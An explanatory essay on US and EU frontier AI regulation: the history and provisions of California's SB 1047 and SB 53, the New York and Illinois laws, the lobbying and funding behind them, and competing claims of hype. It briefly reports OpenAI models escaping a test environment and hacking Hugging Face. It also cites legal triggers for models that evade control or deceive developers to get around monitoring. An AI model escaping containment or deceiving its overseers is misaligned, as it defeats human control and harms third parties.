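# Did fear of superintelligent AI shape frontier AI regulation, and why did AI companies change sides on it?

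## What are frontier AI laws, and what is the dispute about them?

Frontier AI laws aim to prevent very large harms by regulating the companies that build the most capable AI models. Lawmakers call these models "frontier models" and usually identify them by the amount of computing power used to train them. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a law since September 2025. The European Union's AI Act contains comparable rules, but the US Congress has not passed any. The state laws work mostly through disclosure. Developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow what they have published, and report serious incidents to the state.

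People disagree about where these laws came from and whom they serve, and the changing position of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has added to the disagreement. OpenAI opposed California's first frontier bill in 2024 and did not support the second, SB 53, until Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it. In August 2026 it asked the state to make SB 53 stricter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Weeks earlier, two of its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perhaps the evidence changed OpenAI's mind, or perhaps the company gains from publicizing how powerful its products are and from rules that it can afford more easily than smaller rivals can. Some critics argue that exaggerated talk of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual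 work, produced these laws in the first place, while lawmakers neglected harms that AI was already doing.

### California's SB 53, step by step

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became the template for the other state laws. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's public archive of AI legislation, contains the full text that Newsom signed on September 29, 2025.

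The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer" and has a short list of duties. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the act's requirements fall on this group.

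Computing power is only an indirect measure of a model's danger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reasoned in its analysis *SB 53* (2025) that AI has progressed mostly through scaling, which means using more resources for training, so the most capable models at any time are generally those trained with the most computation. The committee also accepted that this link may weaken as training becomes more efficient. The act therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them.

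The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the act further. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
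- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. Lawful federal government activity and a fall in share value do not count either.

Many complaints about AI concern harms outside this definition. A hiring system that rejected 100,000 qualified applicants because of their race would not meet it, since nobody dies, no property is lost, and the damage builds up over many separate decisions. Chatbots that contributed to the deaths of dozens of teenagers over several years would probably not meet it either, because those deaths would not be a single incident.

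The act's central requirement is that every large frontier developer write and publish a "frontier AI framework". The act lists ten topics for the framework, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the risks of using the model inside the company. The act sets no thresholds of its own, so a company could in principle write a weak framework and fully comply with it. But failing to follow the framework is a violation, and the company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

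All frontier developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. Smaller developers' reports contain mostly basic product information, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months.

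Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The category is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Deception by a model is the only trigger that requires no injury or damage. It counts if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face hack fell outside the reporting rules, The Next Web noted, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

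The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues about a breach of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the retaliation, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The Assembly committee pointed out that late amendments removed contractors from these protections, so outside auditors and testers have none under the act.

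Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. An earlier draft set the cap at $10 million and required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped both provisions to meet objections. Nothing in the act lets the state block or delay a release.

### The vetoed bill and the laws that followed

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, went well beyond disclosure. According to the Assembly committee's summary, it covered models above the same computing threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, developers would have needed a safety protocol and a working way to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have issued guidance, and operators of computing clusters would have had to check whether customers intended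 to train a covered model. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeat offenses. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum fine for a first offense would have been about $10 million, ten times the maximum in SB 53.

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. It too had a $100 million cost threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a rewrite, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced most of the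 text with California's and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. The act still differs from California's law in that developers have 72 hours to report an incident, large ones must file a statement naming their main owners before they operate in the state, and a new office within the Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

Illinois added outside checks with SB 315, which requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Both chambers passed the bill almost unanimously, CBS News reported in *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Senate's version of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), prohibits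 the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits tying the auditor's pay to the audit's result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The EU AI Act covers more models and a wider range of harms. All providers of general-purpose models must document them and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Regulators may also consider other criteria, such as the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert them to models below the threshold. The act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights, health and security, so it does not require a minimum number of casualties.

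| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Outside audit | Maximum fine | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training; no release at unreasonable risk | Yes | 10% of training compute cost; 30% for repeats | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Published framework; incident reports in 15 days; whistleblower protection | No | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
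| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Published framework; incident reports in 72 hours; ownership statement | No | $1 million; $3 million for repeats | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as SB 53 | Published framework; incident reports in 72 hours; ownership statement; whistleblower protection | Yes, yearly from 2028 | $1 million; $3 million for repeats | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks due from 2028 |
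| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; heavier duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Model evaluation; mitigation of systemic risk; serious-incident reports; cybersecurity | Not as a general rule | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties apply since August 2025 |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argued in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three state laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer the same models in those states and everywhere else. The dispute over preemption is about whether federal law should override these state laws with an actual national standard. OpenAI (2025), in a post about its letter to Newsom, warned of "a patchwork of state rules" that could slow innovation without improving safety. SB 53 yields wherever federal law preempts it, and it allows the Office of Emergency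 Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. The act also overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Kinds of harm, and what counts as hype

Public debate about these laws often conflates catastrophic risk with existential risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm above a high threshold set in a statute, such as 50 casualties in SB 53. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. SB 53 does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", but its triggers include a model that evades control, which is also what people who worry about extinction tend to fear most.

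Present-day harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination in hiring, deepfakes, fraud, and injury to children using chatbots. The Assembly committee made a similar distinction in September 2025. It counted deepfakes, bias and privacy violations among the risks with real-world impacts, and called loss of control and widespread harm by malicious actors "less-established". But a risk can stop being speculative. Less than a year later, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, though nobody was physically hurt.

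Hype means claims about AI's power or danger that go beyond the evidence available when someone makes them, whatever the speaker's motive. Whether a forecast was hype therefore doesn't depend on whether it later came true.

People can sincerely believe exaggerated claims about AI risk. The committee cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and obtain detailed protocols for making them. The committee reasonably took this as a sign that language models could lower the barriers to dangerous knowledge. But its account mentions no comparison group with only a search engine, and California's expert working group had advised lawmakers to ask how much risk AI adds to what earlier technology already allowed. The exercise therefore doesn't prove that chatbots have put a pandemic within anyone's reach, though someone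 who says it does may be sincere.

Groups with a stake in the rules can still make sound arguments. In the same month, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt small but dangerous developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They were lobbying for changes to the bill, and the same letter called its penalties excessive, but their point about small developers was sound, and the governor's own working group had already made it. Similarly, OpenAI's warnings in 2026 may well have been self-serving, but the hack still happened. The Next Web quotes a cynical reading from the journalist Pranav Dixit that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking, and then takes credit for slowing them down.

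### Three claims that need separate tests

Critics usually combine three claims: hype produced the laws, companies embraced them for profit, and more urgent laws lost out. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

The causal claim is that warnings of catastrophe brought the laws about. Testing it requires a record of who said what to legislators, in what order, and what other pressures they faced. The language of a bill's supporters is not enough. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, described it as putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*. So she thought the language of catastrophe worth using, but her statement doesn't show whether it won any votes or whether the warnings behind it were exaggerated. The case looks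 stronger for SB 1047. In 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described that bill as aimed at harms from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", so legislators were very unlikely to be reacting to damage such models had already done.

The motive claim is that companies changed position for their own gain. The useful evidence is what a company said about each bill, and whether the bill, the company's business or the technology had changed in between. Even a clear sequence of events may not establish the motive. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told California's legislature that SB 53 would formalize what it and other leading developers already did, and would create "a level playing field". Such a law would require little change from Anthropic and would bind its competitors. But a company would also ask for such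 a law if it feared that competition would push everyone to cut corners on safety.

The crowding-out claim is that frontier rules take the place of more urgent ones. Whether frontier bills used up attention, time or political support that other bills needed is a question of fact, but which rules are more urgent is a judgment that counting bills can't settle. Both kinds of law can move forward together. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in the same season as SB 53. In August 2026, a week after asking for a stricter SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Newsom in support of a bill on children's safety with companion chatbots, in *Senate Bill 1119* (2026). But a count of the laws that passed leaves out the bills that died for lack of a hearing.

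Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false. Exaggerated warnings could have persuaded legislators even if companies changed sides because their own models alarmed them, and even if the legislature passed every deepfake and chatbot bill it would have passed anyway. Companies could have changed sides purely for advantage even if legislators wrote the law in response to solid evidence and had time for other bills. And frontier bills could have displaced a law on hiring discrimination without any hype or self-dealing, because a committee used its limited hearing days on a well-documented danger.

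Some of the claims are in tension with each other. If AI companies spread fear to get themselves regulated, it is hard to see why OpenAI and other large technology companies fought SB 1047, unless they wanted regulation in general but objected to that bill.

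## How far did warnings of catastrophe produce the first frontier bills?

Warnings of catastrophe helped bring SB 1047, California's first frontier bill, before legislators, and the committees that reviewed it quoted those warnings as reasons to act. But the bill never became law. The narrower SB 53 passed a year later, after Governor Newsom had asked a group of experts to rethink the state's approach. One of the group's leaders had publicly opposed SB 1047. The warnings' influence is therefore well documented early in the process but harder to trace closer to the governor's decisions on the bills.

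### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter. The letter asked AI developers to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed it. On May 16, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the technology could go "quite wrong" and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers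 included Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field.

Governments used more cautious language. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share their safety test results. Much of the order dealt with other matters, such as discrimination, privacy and jobs. Two days later Britain opened an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

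Both events influenced California's bills. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 used the same computing threshold as Biden's order. The governments at Bletchley commissioned a review of the scientific evidence, led by Bengio, that became the International AI Safety Report. Legislative staff relied on that report when they analyzed SB 53 in 2025.

The open letters had a more visible role. Before California legislators vote on a bill in committee, staff write an analysis of what it does and why it might be needed. In its analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee called regulation "especially urgent with regard to the existential risks" that many people saw in unrestrained AI development. The committee reproduced long passages of the pause letter and the whole extinction statement, and named their best-known signatories. It also quoted Paul Scharre of the Center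 for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who argued that lawmakers who waited for concrete harms would almost certainly act too late.

In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated most of this in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which opens with a newer letter. In the letter, current and former employees of AI companies warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee used the same phrase to describe the danger that the bill would help the state oversee.

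These analyses are strong evidence that the warnings supplied the official case for SB 1047. They are weaker evidence that the warnings won votes, since staff may cite whatever makes a bill sound important, and legislators may not read the analyses. The legislature had also encountered the idea of catastrophic AI risk before the 2023 letters. In 2018 it passed a resolution endorsing the Asilomar Principles, which researchers had drawn up the year before, and the Senate committee highlighted a principle that AI's risks may be "catastrophic or existential". No frontier bill followed for more than five years. In 2023 the letters and the sudden success of ChatGPT arrived together, and either could have prompted legislators to act.

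Wiener gave the Senate committee a more modest argument, a forecast based on a trend that didn't depend on superintelligence. He said that the largest models of early 2024 had used about 10²⁵ operations, and that tests by developers and outside auditors suggested these models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed "warning signs" that much larger ones might. He wanted developers to start testing at the point where nobody could rule out the danger.

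### The donors, the fellows and the sponsors

Critics attribute much of the reach of these warnings to one donor. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harms from future AI models. Most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and counts AI catastrophe among its main concerns. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and its chief executive has since said that the movement's name has "a lot of baggage", according to The Next Web.

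Matsakis reports that Open Philanthropy funded the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for a New American Security. These are the three organizations whose warnings the Senate committee quoted at length, but its analysis didn't mention that they shared a funder. Still, a shared funder doesn't explain why Hinton, Bengio and the heads of competing AI companies signed the extinction statement. Open Philanthropy's money didn't reliably buy support for regulation, either. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and OpenAI still opposed SB 1047.

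The best-known allegation came in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarized the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was leading Congress's work on AI, and his three main allies in that work, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a funded fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing for AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay for such placements. Critics in Politico's report feared that the program would steer Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict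 technology companies sooner.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the fellowships, rejects this account. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, responded in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had incubated the program and given almost $3 million for the first class of fellows, but said he had run it independently. He said Horizon took no policy positions, refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes, and left each fellow's work to the fellow and the host office. He also disputed the charge that former company staff would favor their old employers, saying that some of them were quite critical of those employers.

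Some later evidence supports Horizon. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and found fellows who had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. The same article quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who called it "a conflict of interest" for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. The essays don't rebut his objection, because it applies regardless of what any fellow believed or did.

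Open Philanthropy's staff have disputed that they are allies of the AI companies. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, a member of its AI policy team, posted a colleague's collection of examples of the organization's staff and grantees criticizing frontier developers. He withdrew two names after a reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had never funded their publication.

Congress passed no frontier AI law, so if the network and its fellows influenced policy in Washington, they more likely did so through Biden's executive order. In October 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND and a former adviser to Horizon, told an internal meeting that RAND's work had "informed" a major executive action due from the White House the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. The timing roughly fits Biden's order. California copied the order's threshold, so philanthropically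 connected experts in Washington may have influenced a number in a state law. But chief executives have reason to tell their staff that the work matters, and Matheny's remark doesn't establish that RAND suggested the threshold.

The connection in Sacramento was closer, and it was public. In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its "author", while its "sponsors" are usually outside groups that help develop it and campaign for it. Both committees named SB 1047's sponsors near the top of their analyses. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth organization that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy. Sponsorship doesn't show who drafted which clause, but it does mean that the people who organized the most famous warning of 2023 also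 had a hand in the first major bill to follow it.

### How SB 1047 changed, passed and failed

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. The version the Senate committee examined required developers either to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities or to put safeguards in place before training began. If an unreasonable risk remained, they could not train the model. The bill had no cost threshold yet, and it also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations. The committee accepted the industry's complaint that this was unclear. Even so, the Senate passed the bill in May, 32 to 1.

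Opposition grew over the summer, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions of the bill between June 5 and August 22. The most important change for smaller companies limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Assembly privacy committee removed an exemption for models that developers had judged safe and added outside audits from 2028. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, moved the start of audits from 2028 to 2026, but most of the other late changes favored developers. They now had to take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters, where an earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance". The final text also replaced the sworn certificate with a signed statement of compliance and dropped the ban on starting to train a risky model.

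More than 150 organizations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering its supporters by more than 3 to 1, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The Assembly still approved it on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended text a day later by 30 to 9, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

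Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who had supported the bill, reprinted the governor's veto message on his blog, thezvi, with hostile commentary. Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and was willing for California to act without Congress, but he objected to the bill's design. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, because it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. Finally, he said the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and where they were heading.

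Mowshowitz didn't believe that Newsom would have signed a broader bill. He noted that the governor had recently said he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect", and suspected that some mix of concern for the industry, heavy lobbying and presidential ambition explained the veto. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had raised the objection about small models with the Senate committee in April, arguing that smaller models could pose much greater risks than large ones. Newsom may have adopted the argument because he thought it was good, so the bill he signed a year later is better evidence of how much it mattered to him.

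### The working group and SB 53

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that three academics would help lead the search for a different approach: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at UC Berkeley. Li had been one of the bill's most prominent academic opponents. Lovely (2024) reported in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the investors' campaign against the bill, had recently backed her start-up. Mowshowitz took Li's appointment as a sign that the firm had won.

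The experts' final report, published in June 2025, did not play down catastrophic risk, even though the choice of experts suggested that it would. In his statement in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Wiener said the report emphasized growing evidence of severe risks such as "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". Wiener had every reason to pick the most helpful passage. But the group, with Li among its leaders, was not part of the network that had spread the warnings of 2023, and it still named much the same dangers. That counts against the idea that SB 53 rested only on donor-funded alarm.

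The group disagreed with SB 1047's supporters more about the remedy. When its leaders welcomed SB 53, they summed up their approach, which in practice meant disclosure, as "trust but verify" (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 to protect whistleblowers and set up a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed it on May 28 by 37 votes to 0. He added the transparency duties in July, after the working group had reported, so the unanimous vote does not show support for regulating frontier models.

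The bill also got weaker between July and September. The July version required companies to report any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control that damaged property. The final act requires a report only if the theft or loss of control causes death or bodily injury. The Assembly committee had proposed exempting companies with less than $100 million in revenue, but the final act applies most of its duties only to companies above $500 million. One change made the bill stricter, lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Legislators were evidently bargaining over the burden on companies, and there is no sign that fear was driving them toward the strictest available option.

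The Senate gave SB 53 final approval on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The vote for SB 1047 was nearly the same, at 30 to 9. The Senate, at least, was about as willing to pass the stronger SB 1047 as the weaker SB 53, and the difference in outcome came from the governor.

Newsom's complaint about small models cannot explain his change of mind, because SB 53 also exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. He signed it even though the California Chamber of Commerce had raised its old objection again. In the act's findings, the opening passage that explains why a law is needed, the legislature itself conceded that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary, according to the text in AGORA.

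His demand for evidence fits better, since he now had an expert report to cite, and so does the lighter burden on companies. The Assembly committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" in its September analysis. When Newsom signed the bill, his office also cited the federal government's failure to pass a comprehensive AI policy. By then the Trump administration had revoked Biden's executive order, so Newsom could point to less federal oversight than in 2024.

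### Which harms the documents name

Warnings about extinction and superintelligence appear in several documents that legislators received, but not in the passages that give the official reasons for the two bills.

| Document | Harms named | Language of extinction or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| California Senate Judiciary Committee on SB 1047, April 2024 | Weapons causing mass casualties; $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or from a model's own criminal conduct | Pause letter and extinction statement quoted |
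| California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on SB 1047, June 2024 | Much the same | "Human extinction", in a quoted letter and again in the committee's own summary |
| SB 1047's findings, August 2024 | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; weapons for cyberattacks | None |
| Newsom's veto message, September 2024 | A "major catastrophe"; threats to infrastructure, elections, privacy and jobs | None |
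| California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on SB 53, July 2025 | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; mass manipulation; loss of control | Artificial general intelligence and a "technological singularity" |
| SB 53's findings, September 2025 | Hacking, biological attacks and loss of control | None |

Of the SB 53 papers, the committee's July 2025 analysis comes closest to discussing superintelligence. The committee described a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and a possible "singularity" in which such a system creates its own successors. It cited Altman's prediction that this level might be only "a few thousand days" away. But it noted that some experts doubted whether these milestones were close or even attainable, and then spent several pages on more specific dangers.

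Some of the evidence on those dangers was a poor match for the bill. The committee's example of a chemical threat was a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules. Within six hours it proposed 40,000 potential chemical weapons. The system was small and specialized, and fell far below the computing threshold in either bill. The example supports Newsom's argument against SB 1047 at least as well as it supports SB 53.

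The difference between the committee papers and the statutes has two plausible explanations. Supporters may have worried mainly about extinction but written the bills around dangers that sounded more respectable. Or they may have worried about weapons and cyberattacks all along, and used the extinction letters because they were the most impressive endorsements available. Wiener, Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice and Teri Olle of Economic Security California all told Lovely that they were far more focused on catastrophes well short of extinction. Lovely does not cite anyone from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the sponsor most closely associated with warnings of extinction, on this point. The coalition may well have included some people with each motive.

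SB 53, which came later and followed an expert review, is weaker than SB 1047 but more explicit about loss of control, the fear that critics consider most speculative. Its findings mention loss of control by name, while SB 1047's findings mention only AI that is "not properly subject to human controls".

### Two opposite complaints about hype

*California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, blamed SB 1047 on fear. It argued that billionaires had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a movement convinced that AI could end humanity, and that this movement had exploited a "political vacuum". Legislators heard one side because most academics and companies had seen no reason to lobby until the bill appeared. Li warned that the bill would cripple academic research. Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur, said that it should regulate applications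 instead of the technology, because the same model can serve many harmless purposes and a few harmful ones. Pluribus News reported that Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, dismissed the bill as based on "science fiction fantasies".

The votes fit part of this account. Only one senator voted against the bill in May, before most of its opponents had organized, and nine did in August. But the bill passed both houses after legislators had heard from all those opponents, so a lack of organized opposition cannot be the main reason it passed. Leading researchers were also split over the bill. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while Li, Ng and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, opposed it, so Reason's contrast between the safety movement and "mainstream experts" is too simple.

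Supporters of SB 1047 complained in turn that the industry was exaggerating the bill's dangers. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which campaigns for technology regulation, told Pluribus News that she was "astonished" to see the "AI hype machine" turn against the bill. LeCun predicted that AI start-ups would "just die". Other critics warned that founders could go to jail over innocent paperwork mistakes, and that a required "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). Lovely accused Andreessen Horowitz's founders and partners of lying when they told the public that the bill would require developers to certify that their models could not cause harm.

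The bill's text mostly supports Lovely. By August very few start-ups could have afforded to train a model that the bill covered, and the bill stated that "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty. In June the Assembly committee had tried to correct a "misconception" about the bill by explaining that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. Some of the alarm had a basis in earlier drafts. The April version included a certificate under penalty of perjury and had no cost threshold. But perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false, so an innocent mistake would not have put anyone in prison. Opponents who had read only the first draft could have repeated many of these claims honestly, but that is harder to believe of a firm that was running a campaign against the bill.

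Both sides may have exaggerated, supporters about how close AI was to threatening humanity and opponents about what a safety plan would cost. Warnings about AI got SB 1047 to Newsom's desk, but he vetoed it in 2024, and the opponents' warnings about the bill may have contributed to that decision.

### What a counterfactual test would need

The sequence of events suggests that warnings of catastrophe, and groups that had organized around them, put frontier regulation on California's agenda but did not determine what the state enacted. The bill that most closely reflected those fears failed, and the one that passed did so after an expert review and a round of concessions to industry.

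A researcher would still need to estimate what would have happened without the warnings, for example by comparing states. Legislators in Colorado had access to the same open letters, but the broad AI law that Governor Jared Polis reluctantly signed there in 2024 was about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. So national publicity was not enough to produce a frontier bill. California also had Wiener, an organized group of sponsors and the headquarters of most of the companies concerned. With so few states and so many differences between them, a comparison could only suggest which of these factors mattered.

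The test would also have to separate the warnings from other pressures at the time. Pluribus News reported that many state policymakers believed they had waited too long to regulate social media and were determined not to repeat the mistake. Wiener said something similar when he told the Assembly committee that SB 1047 applied "hard lessons learned over the last decade". A legislator with that experience might have wanted early rules for AI even if nobody had warned of extinction.

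Private records would help more than public statements. Early drafts and the correspondence between Wiener's office and the sponsors could show where particular clauses came from. Memos from the governor's staff could show which objections to SB 1047 influenced him. Researchers could also give legislative aides the same bill with different justifications, such as extinction or hacking, or with no stated danger, and measure their support. This would test whether warnings of catastrophe persuade people, but not whether anyone would have written the bill without them.

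People inside the funded network don't agree that public alarm was what mattered. The Open Philanthropy staff member lukeprog argued that most concrete progress on worst-case AI risks came from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples include export controls on chips and the companies' own safety policies. His employer pays for such work, so he has an interest in this view. He adds that many of those people had read warnings about AI years earlier. If he is right, a study of only the famous 2023 letters would miss much of the influence of those earlier warnings.

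The warnings of 2023 may have contributed indirectly to SB 53, a law that the people who issued them would have considered too weak. Newsom announced the working group on the day he vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener based SB 53's transparency rules on the group's report. Without SB 1047, there would probably have been no such group in 2024, and perhaps no frontier law in California by the end of 2025.

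## Did warnings or incidents drive the new rules of 2026?

Illinois and California were already working on the audit laws they enacted in 2026 when the year's most alarming events became public. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. In September, several Anthropic researchers warned that AI could kill everyone. The incident and the warnings had more influence on later proposals, especially Governor Newsom's plan in November for emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its own successors. Some parts of that plan would fix failures that the July incident exposed, while others would guard against dangers that have not yet appeared.

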